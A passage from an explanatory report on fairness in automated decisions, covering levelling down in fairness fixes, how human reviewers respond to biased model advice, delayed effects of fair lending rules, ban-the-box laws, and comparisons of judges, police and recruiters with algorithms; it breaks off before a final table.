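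The results differ for tabular data, which most welfare offices and banks use. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight fixes on data about income, credit, reoffending, bank deposits and health care. These fixes mostly transferred favourable decisions from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one. The disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions rose significantly in 64.1% of 256 comparisons and fell in only 3.1%, while the advantaged group's rate fell in 52.0%. Reweighting, for example, took the advantaged group's average rate from 48.9% to 44.6% and the disadvantaged group's from 34.8% to 38.5%.

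Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found levelling down in tabular data from American census surveys. The fix set separate thresholds for each group to equalise both true positive and false positive rates. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex, because the groups can match on both rates only at a level that the hardest group to predict can reach. Few auditors would approve the result, since accuracy stayed within one point of the original model's in only 1.7% of the cases where the fix narrowed a race or sex gap.

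The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one counts favourable decisions and the other counts correct ones. Chen, Li and colleagues also tested a fix that equalises error rates. On average, it raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate by 2.5 points and its false positive rate by 5.7 points. It lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate by 4.3 points and its false positive rate by 1.1 points. If half the people in each group were qualified, accuracy would fall by 1.6 points in both groups. So a bank can distribute loans more evenly while making more mistakes in both groups. Whether the disadvantaged group gains then depends on whether mistaken approvals help the people who get them, and a loan that someone cannot repay may not help them.

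Levelling down has also occurred in a system used by the public. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads for opportunities such as housing to make their audiences more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the settlement's compliance figures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. If the price of showing an ad rises by 10%, a fixed budget buys about 9% fewer showings. The settlement's measures did not require Meta to maintain the total number of showings.

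### Whether equality can be worth the loss

Tomar takes the term "levelling down" from Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, who object to strict equality as the default aim of fairness fixes. In their view, a developer who makes some people worse off for the sake of equality has to show who lost, how much they lost and why equality was worth it. Researchers working on fairness fixes rarely do this. The three would instead start from the harm each group suffers and try to reduce it.

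Moral philosophers have long disputed whether making people equal by harming some of them is good in any way. Temkin credits Derek Parfit with naming the "levelling down objection" in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, although critics of equality had used the argument long before. The objection is that people who think inequality is bad in itself seem committed to saying that removing it is always an improvement in one respect. Blinding everyone who can see would then be better in one way, since it would make them equal to people who are already blind, but to many readers it seems no improvement at all. Someone who instead gives extra weight to helping the worse-off has a reason to improve the test for group B but none to make it worse for group A.

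Moderate egalitarians answer that equality is one value among several, and that levelling down always makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012) thought this answer was insufficient because a moral theory can give the right verdict and still be wrong about what counts in favour of an outcome.

Egalitarians can also deny the objection's assumption that a change cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, also by Temkin, argues that the objection can be resisted. Other egalitarians hold that inequality is unjust rather than bad, so they object to the wrongful treatment that produced a gap and need not welcome every way of closing it.

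The disagreement came up during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Savulescu and Cameron supported locking down only the elderly, arguing that keeping everyone at home would be levelling down. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024) defends the egalitarian side. An elderly person might reasonably care whether others share the restriction, even if sharing it does not shorten it.

The case for equality is strongest when there is a fixed amount of something to share. If a hospital has 100 places in a nursing programme, each place that one group gives up goes to someone in another group, so no places are lost by dividing them equally. Cancer detection is different, because finding a tumour in one patient takes nothing from another. The objection to making groups equal by serving people worse seems decisive there, at least when the only aim is to close the gap.

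### Raising the worst result

Minimax fairness drops the gap altogether. Training looks for the model whose highest group error is as low as possible:

minimise max{error(A), error(B)}.

In the cancer example, the highest error is 20% before the correction and 22% after, so this rule rejects the correction. But the rule ignores the better-off group's error unless it becomes the highest. It would accept a model that misses 19% of cancers in both groups, even though that model would find 10 more cancers in group B and miss 90 more in group A than the uncorrected model.

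Zietlow and colleagues pursued this aim by generating artificial photographs of whichever group the network currently performed worst on. When they split people by sex and by whether they had the attribute in question, the lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In a simpler test that used fewer pictures and split people only by sex, both the lowest group accuracy and overall accuracy rose slightly. But the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer who looked only at that gap would have rejected the better model.

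Something similar may have happened in the chest X-ray experiment. Cherepanova and colleagues report that minimax training did not reduce the gap on the test images, but average AUC rose from 0.816 to 0.840 for men and from 0.781 to 0.840 for women. A gap remained because the model still performed better for men on some conditions and for women on others. With 234 images this is weak evidence, but the method did well at minimax's aim of improving results for the worst-off group.

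### Minimum rates, guarantees and more data

A regulator could instead require a test to meet a minimum detection rate in every group, as Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose, catching, say, at least 85% of cancers. Someone has to choose and defend that minimum, and detection rates may still differ between groups above it. A developer may also meet it by lowering the threshold for calling people back, which increases false positives. Suppose group B includes 99,000 healthy people, and catching 50 more cancers there raises the false positive rate from 5% to 8%. Another 2,970 healthy people would be called back, about 59 for each extra cancer found. The regulator therefore also needs to limit the false positive rate.

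*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests requiring equality while guaranteeing that no group ends up worse off than it would be without a fairness requirement. (The text says "better off", evidently by mistake.) The combination rules out levelling down, but in the cancer example it would require 90% detection in both groups, which may not be achievable. The guarantee also prevents transfers between groups, so if the 100 nursing places had gone unfairly to one group, it would protect that group's share.

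Chen, Li and colleagues tried to avoid taking anything away by applying a fix only to the disadvantaged group. Its members got more favourable decisions and the advantaged group kept what it had, which meant selecting about one more person in every 100. This suits a lender with money to spare but not a programme that is already full, and it openly treats people differently according to their group.

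More data can help one group without hurting another, and Zietlow and colleagues advise developers to keep collecting it for whichever group has the highest error. This works best when the model has seen too few examples. More data will not fix a label that measures the wrong thing, such as cost instead of illness. In a benefits office, labelling a new file requires an investigation, so collecting more data on foreign nationals would mean investigating more of them.

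## What happens to a fix when people use the model

Researchers usually test a fairness fix on a model's output. In most welfare offices, banks and personnel departments, a person reads that output before anything happens to an applicant, as the enforcement officers did in Amsterdam. That person already has beliefs about the groups involved and may follow or ignore the advice. The decisions then change applicants' lives, so a fix that treats two groups equally today can leave one of them worse off next year.

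### Group-blind advice and a prejudiced caseworker

A common fix is to leave the protected trait out of the model. If an office applies the predictions automatically, two applicants who differ only in nationality get the same result. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, showed that this fix can fail when a prejudiced person uses the predictions to decide.

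Suppose equal numbers of citizens and foreign nationals apply to the housing office, with files that look alike. Errors occur in 19% of the citizens' files and 21% of the foreign nationals', a difference of 2 percentage points. A caseworker believes the figures are 25% and 35%, a difference of 10 points. The model can give the caseworker either a single group-blind figure of 20% or a separate figure for each group.

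If the caseworker learns from evidence, giving the model's figure a weight of 0.8 and their own belief a weight of 0.2, the group-blind figure lowers their average estimate of the error rate from 30% to 22% (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 20). But they learn nothing about the difference between the groups, so they still believe it is 10 points. Separate figures for each group correct both estimates, and the difference they believe exists falls to 3.6 points (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2).

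| | Citizens | Foreign nationals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 19% | 21% | 2 |
| Caseworker alone | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Caseworker with group-blind advice | 17% | 27% | 10 |
| Caseworker with group-specific advice | 20.2% | 23.8% | 3.6 |
| Group-blind predictions, applied automatically | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Group-specific predictions, applied automatically | 19% | 21% | 2 |

Leaving out nationality produces the smallest difference when the office automates the decision and the largest when a caseworker makes it. Group-specific advice also makes the caseworker more accurate, so here the office does not have to choose between accuracy and equal treatment. Removing close proxies for nationality can backfire in the same way, because they also carry information about the true difference.

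In the simplest version of the theory, the weight on the advice is

*nτ*² ÷ (2*σ*² + *nτ*²),

where *n* is the number of past cases behind the prediction, *σ*² is how much individual outcomes vary, and *τ*² is how unsure the caseworker is of their own belief. A caseworker who is completely certain has a *τ*² of zero and learns nothing from any advice.

The argument also holds only if the prejudice is a mistaken belief. Better information will not help if the caseworker dislikes foreigners. Group-specific advice could do harm if the records exaggerate the difference between groups, because it would then seem to confirm the prejudice. In many settings, the law may also forbid an office to give its staff separate predictions by nationality.

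Gillis and colleagues tested the idea on 1,241 people recruited online, who guessed how others had scored on a six-question maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's gender, age and education, along with an average score from earlier test-takers. Some participants saw averages that combined women and men, and others saw a separate average for each sex. Women had done better than men, but participants who saw combined averages guessed that women had done worse. Those who saw separate averages rated the sexes about equally.

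These preliminary results fit the theory less well than they first appear to. The comparison weights the profiles to match the real test-takers, among whom fewer women than men had a four-year degree. When the women and men had the same ages and education, participants given combined averages rated them about equally, and separate averages made the guesses more accurate but widened the gap by pushing the women's ratings above the men's. Participants had apparently misjudged how education relates to women's scores, rather than thinking less of women than of similar men. The experiment is decent evidence that group-specific advice can correct a mistaken belief, but it did not test the theory on people with a prejudice like the caseworker's.

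### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Personnel staff earned more if they picked people who were good at the sums, and bankers earned more if they picked people who repaid more of the loan.

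About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" model, which didn't use those two inputs. The researchers had first tried standard correction software, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once. They told the professionals who received advice whether the model might lead them to discriminate.

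The professionals followed fair and discriminatory advice at the same low rate. Even when the model strongly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Ignoring the advice cost them money. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), which gives a fuller account, reports that bankers with the generic model got back an average of 110 points on a loan of 100, but would have got back 120 by always following it. The professionals also rated the two models as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which one could discriminate.

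Fair advice did reduce one bias. Professionals deciding alone chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time, and those with the fair model showed no such preference. Those with the generic model favoured men, mainly because of how male professionals responded.

Fair advice made no difference to discrimination by nationality. German professionals favoured German applicants as much with the fair model as they did alone. The theory of Gillis and colleagues would predict this for advice that leaves nationality out, but it would not predict the result for gender. The generic model increased discrimination against Italians, even among Italian professionals, who had shown none when they decided alone. The preferences professionals had stated beforehand influenced their choices about equally in all three groups, so the fair model neither restrained those preferences nor helped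 people act on them more precisely.

### Participants who followed biased advice about 90% of the time

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found much greater reliance on a model. They asked 528 people recruited online to screen résumés for 16 occupations. Each task had five male candidates: two white, two from one other racial group, and one who was clearly unqualified. The four qualified candidates had about equally good résumés. Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates, so anyone who rejected the unqualified one had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

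The recommendations came from a simulated model whose bias the researchers controlled. In the moderate condition, the researchers based the bias on tests of real language models. In the severe condition, the model recommended every qualified candidate of one race and none of the other. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| Recommendations | How often the model favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
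|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed the severe bias about 90% of the time for these jobs, whichever race it favoured, and about 85% of the time for low-status jobs. The 90% is the share of choices in which the favoured race got two of the three places. The gap between candidates' chances is smaller. If a model severely favours white candidates and participants follow it 90% of the time, a white candidate has a 95% chance of selection and an equally good candidate of the other race has a 55% chance, a gap of 40 percentage points.

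Participants with a low opinion of the model were still influenced by it. For high-status jobs, those who rated the recommendations as poor were much less likely to favour white candidates when the model severely favoured the other race. Those who called the recommendations unimportant largely resisted a severe bias that matched common stereotypes, but a severe bias against the stereotype shifted their choices by about 49 percentage points on average. They may have been watching only for the kind of discrimination they expected.

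One possible remedy was to have participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. This seemed to shift their choices away from the stereotype by about 13 points, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant, and participants' test scores did not predict their decisions.

### Human review as a safeguard

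The two experiments found different levels of reliance on advice, and their designs probably explain part of the difference. Participants in the American study had to choose among four equally good résumés, so they lost nothing by letting the model break the tie. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in income, education and interview score, and had strong views about which of these mattered.

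Review works as a safeguard only if reviewers reject unfair advice more often than fair advice. The European professionals didn't. The Americans' choices closely matched the model's advice unless its bias was extreme, and even then they mostly followed it.

Someone who ignores a model when choosing between two options will still agree with it about half the time. Agreeing 55% of the time is therefore like following the model in 10% of cases and ignoring it in the rest, and agreeing 90% of the time is like following it in 80%. Suppose a reviewer deciding alone would produce a gap of 5 percentage points between two groups.

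| Reviewer | Final gap, if the model's gap is 20 points | Final gap, if a fix has removed the model's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice in 10% of cases | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Follows the advice in 80% of cases | 17 | 1 |

The sceptical reviewer blocks most of the biased model's harm and most of the fix's benefit, while the trusting reviewer lets nearly all of both through. An office that knows only that a human checks every decision cannot tell which kind of reviewer it has.

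European law relies heavily on such checks. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, partly to protect people from discrimination. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's own EU Policy Lab, concludes that oversight alone is insufficient and may perpetuate discrimination. TechDispatch (2025), a data protection briefing, lists three mistaken assumptions about overseers: that they know what to do, are able to do it, and have suitable intentions. Professionals interviewed after the European experiment asked for guidance on when to override a model and generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

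This evidence does not justify removing people from these decisions. In both experiments, the reviewers had almost no information about the applicants beyond what the model had, whereas a caseworker can phone an applicant or ask for a missing document. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of credit decisions that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Wilson and colleagues also want to keep people involved, because they are flexible and accountable.

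An office should measure what staff review of the model's recommendations achieves. It could add deliberately biased recommendations to a practice set and see whether staff reject them more often than sound ones. It could also record the reason for every override and compare how groups fare in the final decisions as well as in the model's output.

### Loans that lower credit scores

Even a fix that survives review can harm people later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what happens to borrowers after a bank equalises its approval rates. A borrower who repays gets a better credit score, and one who defaults gets a worse one. If *ρ* is the chance of repayment, the expected change in a borrower's score is

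*ρ* × (gain from repaying) − (1 − *ρ*) × (loss from defaulting).

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 100. A loan then raises the expected score of anyone with more than a two in three chance of repaying. If the bank earns €1 on a repaid loan and loses €4 on a default, it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. The bank's cutoff is therefore stricter than the borrowers' own interests require.

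Group A has 500 applicants, of whom 400 have a 90% chance of repaying and 100 have a 40% chance. Group B has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 90% chance, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. The bank picks the most profitable policy that meets whatever fairness rule applies. Within each group, it lends first to the applicants most likely to repay.

| Rule | Group B approved | Repay | Default | Average score change in group B |
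|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 20 of 100 | 18 | 2 | +7.0 |
| Equal approval rates | 80 of 100 | 51 | 29 | −3.5 |
| Equal approval among those who would repay | 50 of 100 | 39 | 11 | +8.5 |

With no fairness rule, the bank approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. If approval rates must be equal (statistical parity), the bank's cheapest option is to keep approving 80% of group A and approve 80% of group B too, which means lending to 30 people who will probably default. The 29 defaults take 2,900 points off group B's scores and the 51 repayments add 2,550, so the group's average score falls and the loans leave many borrowers worse off.

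The rule in the last row equalises true positive rates, which here means that, among applicants who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan. It raises group B's average the most, but the bank meets it partly by rejecting about 106 group A applicants who have a 90% chance of repaying.

Liu and colleagues describe the effect of more lending with an outcome curve, which rises and then falls. In this example, group B's average gain peaks when the bank approves 50% of the group. Above about 54%, group B does worse than it would with no fairness rule, and above about 71% its average score falls. Either fairness rule can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the numbers. In some cases, including this one, equal approval rates cause a decline and equal true positive rates do not. Simulations based on American credit scores from 2003 gave results in line with the theory.

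The danger is smaller if the bank underestimates how well group B repays. Some of the extra loans would then go to people who were already good risks, and Liu and colleagues found that such underestimates make a decline in scores less likely. The theory also assumes that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged on average and that the bank is at least as cautious as borrowers' interests require, though a lender that profits from late fees might be less cautious. And a credit score is only part of someone's welfare, since a loan can pay for training or a car even if the borrower later defaults.

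*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) identifies conditions under which a fairer policy is eventually better for the lender too, so the earlier results do not mean that banks should avoid fairness rules. In the example, a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying earns the bank nothing on average, but can expect to gain 20 points. Lending to people just below that level costs the bank little now and gives it better customers later. If the fairness rule never lowers any group's approval rate, that kind of improvement is enough for a bank that gives fairness very little weight to increase that weight at no eventual cost. If the rule can reduce lending to the better-off group, the bank's gains on one group must also outweigh its losses on the other.

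Valdrighi and colleagues warn that if a bank counts only its mistaken predictions, it can seem to improve when its applicants become less creditworthy, because people who are very unlikely to repay are easy to classify. The bank also needs to track what happens to applicants. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a training method that uses this kind of follow-up data, such as borrowers' savings two years after the decision, and does not require a formula for how loans affect people.

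### Removing the question about criminal records

People may also change their behaviour when a procedure changes. Recorded interviews deterred women in a hiring experiment by Monash University researchers. Employers who lose a piece of information may start guessing it. Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Supporters hoped the laws would help black men, who are more likely than white men to have a record.

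For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2016) sent about 15,000 fictitious online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. The applicants were young men without a college education, some with a criminal record, whose names were common among either black or white Americans. According to early figures in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Economics*, white applicants got 7% more callbacks than black applicants before the change and 45% more afterwards. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* reports that the gap grew sixfold among companies that had previously asked about criminal records.

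Agan and Starr attribute this to statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by what one believes about their group. Suppose an employer avoids people with criminal records and thinks that 40% of black applicants have one, compared with 10% of white applicants. If the application form asks about records, a black applicant without one can say so. Without the question, the employer may assume there is a 40% chance that he has one. The employer's mistaken belief persists because the employer no longer has the information that would have corrected it, much as the caseworker's 10-point belief persisted despite group-blind advice.

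The laws improved the prospects of people with records, which was one of their aims, but the people they harmed were largely black men without records. Starr, a law professor, said the policy had "backfired" as a way of increasing black men's access to employment.

The Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination*, however, describes work by Shoag and Veuger, who concluded that the laws helped low-skilled African American workers and probably harmed women, who are less likely to have a criminal record. But Doleac found that black and Hispanic men without college degrees were significantly less likely to have a job after the laws came in.

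A callback is also only the first step towards a job, and fictitious applicants never reach the later ones. The experiment covered only men applying for entry-level jobs in two places. Because black men are more likely to have a record, a law could in principle raise their employment overall while hurting those without one. The experiment is strong evidence of how these employers reacted, but the effect on overall black employment remains in dispute.

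Agan and Starr limit their conclusion to laws that remove the question and do nothing else. They suggest governments could combine these laws with better enforcement against racial discrimination, or with larger tax credits for hiring people with records, so that employers have less reason to guess who has one.

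## How human decisions compare with automated ones

The employers who guessed at criminal records discriminated without using a model. Whether an office should use a model to replace or assist its staff depends partly on how biased the staff already are. Amsterdam checked this, but few other offices have. A model is easier to test than a caseworker, because anyone with access can run it twice on the same file with one detail changed, while a caseworker would remember the file.

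### Why human bias is hard to measure

Error and bias in human decisions are hard to measure. A judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether that person would have turned up for trial, so nobody can count the judge's needless detentions. Files rarely record the real reason for a decision. Officials also differ from one another, which an office-wide average can hide. Suppose ten caseworkers handle equal numbers of files. One wrongly flags foreign nationals 30 percentage points more often than citizens, and the other nine treat the groups alike. The office as a whole then shows a gap of 3 points, which looks like a mild prejudice shared by everyone.

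Researchers often try to make up for the missing reasons by comparing people whose records look alike. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, showed how much the answer depends on how "alike" is defined. They studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person has a weapon.

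| Whom the researchers compared | How much more often officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians than white ones |
|---|---|
| Everyone stopped | 13 to 14 percentage points |
| People with the same recorded details | 3 to 4 points |
| People with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon | about 15 points |

The middle row leaves out much of the problem, although it looks like the most careful comparison. The recorded details include "furtive movements", which are correlated with race and are weak evidence that someone is armed. If officers write that phrase more often about Black pedestrians and then frisk them because of it, a comparison restricted to people with the phrase on their form will miss the effect, which is called included-variable bias. The last row is higher than the first because the white pedestrians police stopped were, on average, more likely to have a weapon.

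Outcomes are missing here too, because officers learn whether someone has a weapon only if they frisk them. So Jung and colleagues calculated how wrong their risk estimates would have to be to change the conclusion. Even if the errors were as large as those caused by leaving out two key sections of the police form, the gap would be at least 7.5 points.

Another common method, the outcome test, compares how often searches succeed. A lower success rate for one group suggests that police search that group on weaker grounds, but success rates can also differ when officers apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose officers search anyone with more than a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If half of those searched in group A have an 80% chance and half have a 20% chance, while everyone searched in group B has a 20% chance, searches succeed 50% of the time in group A and 20% in group B. When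 Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, applied the standard test to California police stops, it indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the large agencies. Their own test, which requires gaps in both the success rate and the search rate, consistently indicated discrimination against racial minorities.

### Matched applications

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties. A researcher can write one job application, put a Dutch name on half the copies and a Moroccan name on the rest, and send each copy to a randomly chosen employer. If 150 of 500 employers call the Dutch applicant and 100 of 500 call the Moroccan one, the 10-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, so the name must have caused it. Agan and Starr used this method to study what happens when employers remove questions about criminal records.

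The method measures only the effect of the name. An employer who demands a diploma the job doesn't require may exclude far more minority applicants than white ones, but the method won't detect this because the fictitious applicants it compares have the same diploma. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled such a requirement illegal because it shut out Black employees and had little to do with job performance. American law calls this kind of unjustified effect disparate impact, whether or not anyone intended it. The method also can't be used to study bail hearings, because researchers can't send a fictitious defendant to one.

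### Lenient and strict judges

Courts that assign cases to judges at random provide a different kind of experiment, because each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. Suppose one judge releases almost everyone, and 20% of the white defendants and 30% of the Black defendants then miss court or are arrested again. The same rates should hold among a stricter judge's defendants if the ones that judge jailed were released too. The table shows what these rates imply about the stricter judge.

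| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the stricter judge | 100 | 100 |
| Expected to commit misconduct if all were released | 20 | 30 |
| Released | 76 | 64 |
| Committed misconduct after release | 12 | 15 |
| Release rate among those who would behave | 64/80 = 80% | 49/70 = 70% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 12/20 = 60% | 15/30 = 50% |

The judge's release rate is 12 percentage points higher for white defendants. Among defendants who would behave the same way after release, the gap is 10 points, so the difference in risk accounts for only 2 of the 12 points.

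Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points (62%) were disparate impact, meaning that judges released white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct at different rates. They found some disparate impact in the decisions of 87% of judges, with more among stricter judges and those who saw a smaller share of Black defendants. Both racial bias and statistical discrimination contributed to the disparate impact.

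These estimates rest on three assumptions. The first is that cases are assigned to judges at random. The second is that the trend among the most lenient judges would continue to the point where a judge released everybody. No New York judge does this, so the researchers had to extrapolate, and the trend might change. The third is that the risk of misconduct is the only legitimate reason to jail someone before trial. New York law is narrower and tells judges to consider only whether a defendant will miss court, but the main result held under different definitions of misconduct.

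Whether a defendant is arrested again depends partly on where police patrol, so two defendants with the same "misconduct potential" may not behave the same way. Arnold and colleagues accept this, and their estimate measures only the discrimination that bail judges add to whatever came before the hearing.

### An algorithm in the judge's place

Because judges are assigned by chance, researchers can also test an algorithm on past cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80 of 100. A researcher can have the algorithm select 10 more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90. The court already knows how all 90 behaved, so the researcher can compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the 80 the stricter judge released. If the algorithm's group committed fewer crimes, the algorithm chose better than the stricter judge.

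Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used chance assignment in this way and then simulated replacing all of the judges' decisions. Ranking defendants by predicted risk could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. A city could not have both gains in full. In the simulation, these gains were possible alongside smaller racial disparities, and violent crime also fell.

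Simulating the complete replacement of judges requires a stronger assumption than comparing two judges, because the algorithm would release some people whom every judge might have jailed. The simulation has to assume that these people would behave much like released defendants with similar records. If judges jailed them because of something in the courtroom that the records omit, the estimated gains are too high. Judges may also care about things other than the crime the algorithm predicts. The figures also assume that everyone follows the algorithm's rankings, but real judges can override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

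Other evidence is less favourable to algorithms. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020), an earlier analysis of New York bail cases, examined an algorithm trained without data on race. The algorithm recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used risk tool, had a similar gap.

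The algorithm's eight-point gap is nearly twice the 4.2 points estimated for the judges. The two numbers are directly comparable only if the algorithm and the judges release about the same share of defendants, since an algorithm that released everybody would have no gap at all. The finding does not contradict the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, because an algorithm can jail fewer Black defendants than judges do and still favour white defendants over Black defendants who pose the same risk.

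Judges' decisions can also be corrected, at least in simulation. Arnold and colleagues simulated release quotas for each race, set to cancel each judge's estimated disparate impact. Quotas for the most discriminatory judges cut average disparate impact by 36%, and quotas for all judges almost eliminated it. Quotas based on the raw 6.8-point gap overcorrected slightly and put white defendants at a disadvantage. Courts might well reject such quotas, but comparing a corrected algorithm with uncorrected judges gives the algorithm an unfair advantage.

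### Recruiters and an AI tool score the same interviews

Hiring allows a more direct comparison, because a person and a machine can judge the same interview without either affecting the other. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to a recorded interview, in which candidates answer five set questions alone, by audio or video. Four professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored 1,019 interviews on the same criteria. The tool is part of an interview platform that most Fortune 100 companies use. Its makers trained it on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews, and it scores candidates from the transcript alone.

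The tool scored women higher than men by 0.25 standard deviations, while the recruiters scored men higher by 0.11. The next table shows how this affects a shortlist of the top quarter of candidates. Underrepresented minorities here are mostly Black and Hispanic.

| | Share of people interviewed | Share of recruiters' top quarter | Share of AI tool's top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37.1% | 51.9% |
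| Underrepresented minorities | 32% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

The share of women was therefore nearly 15 percentage points higher on the AI tool's shortlist than on the recruiters', and the share of minority candidates was 7 points higher. Avery and colleagues report even larger differences for the top 10%, but that comparison is not very reliable because the recruiters gave so many candidates the same score that their top 10% was the same group as their top quarter.

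Having more women on the shortlist does not by itself make the tool fairer. The tool's gap between the sexes is more than twice the recruiters' gap, and its shortlist differs more from the pool of people interviewed. The recruiters came closer to equal treatment if the women interviewed were no better than the men, but if the women were better, the tool may have detected something the recruiters missed.

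To find out who judged better, the researchers looked up the candidates on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80% of them. They calculated how much a candidate's chance of success rose with each standard deviation of score, roughly the distance from an average candidate to one who scored higher than 84% of the others.

| Outcome a year later | AI tool's score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
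| New job or role | +7.2 points | +3.9 points |
| In work, among those unemployed when they applied | +7.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Senior job title | +6.1 points | −1.2 points |

The AI tool predicted all three outcomes better than the recruiters did, and its scores predicted success about equally well for men and women. But both sets of scores were weak predictors. The tool's scores explained about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6%. When both scores are included in the same calculation, the tool's lead on the first two outcomes is also statistically uncertain.

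Getting a job elsewhere is also an imperfect sign of ability, since it depends on other employers' prejudices. Many large employers use the same platform, so some candidates the tool rates highly may have found work because another company's copy of the tool also rated them highly.

Avery and colleagues attribute the recruiters' weaker predictions partly to common human failings. Recruiters' scores for a candidate's first answer correlated with their scores for later answers at more than 0.80, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the tool, which suggests that recruiters made up their minds early. Their scores also became less predictive as the day went on. This explanation is plausible, but there were only four recruiters, and they had heard or seen the candidates, while the tool had only read their words. A confident voice could raise all five of a candidate's scores even if the recruiter had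 not made a decision after the first answer.

### The applicants who never recorded an interview

All of those comparisons exclude applicants who dropped out before being scored. The researchers had randomly assigned applicants to a recorded interview, a live Zoom interview, or a control group that only had to click a link to confirm their interest.

| Next step | Applicants | Share who completed it | Share among applicants with the best quarter of CVs |
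|---|---|---|---|
| Click a link | 667 | 85% | 89% |
| Live interview | 94 | 68% | 70% |
| Recorded interview | 2,535 | 40% | 40% |

Recorded interviews discouraged strong applicants as much as weak ones. Men and women were about equally likely to click the link, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview. There was no similar difference by race. Telling applicants that AI rather than a person would score the recording lowered completion by 3 points, which could be due to chance. Completion was 6 points lower for video than for audio.

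In a separate experiment, the researchers showed 606 people with suitable skills one of the job advertisements and an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. Those invited to record themselves thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% among those invited to a live interview, so they expected more competition. They also thought the process was less fair, rating it 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8. These beliefs help explain why so many people dropped out, but not why more women than men did.

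A rough calculation combines the two stages for 1,000 applicants, 44% of them women, as in the experiment. It assumes that live interviews lose the same share of men and women, which the experiment was too small to check, and that the recruiters and the tool would favour each sex as much in live interviews as they did in recorded ones. A shortlist of 100 would contain the following numbers of women.

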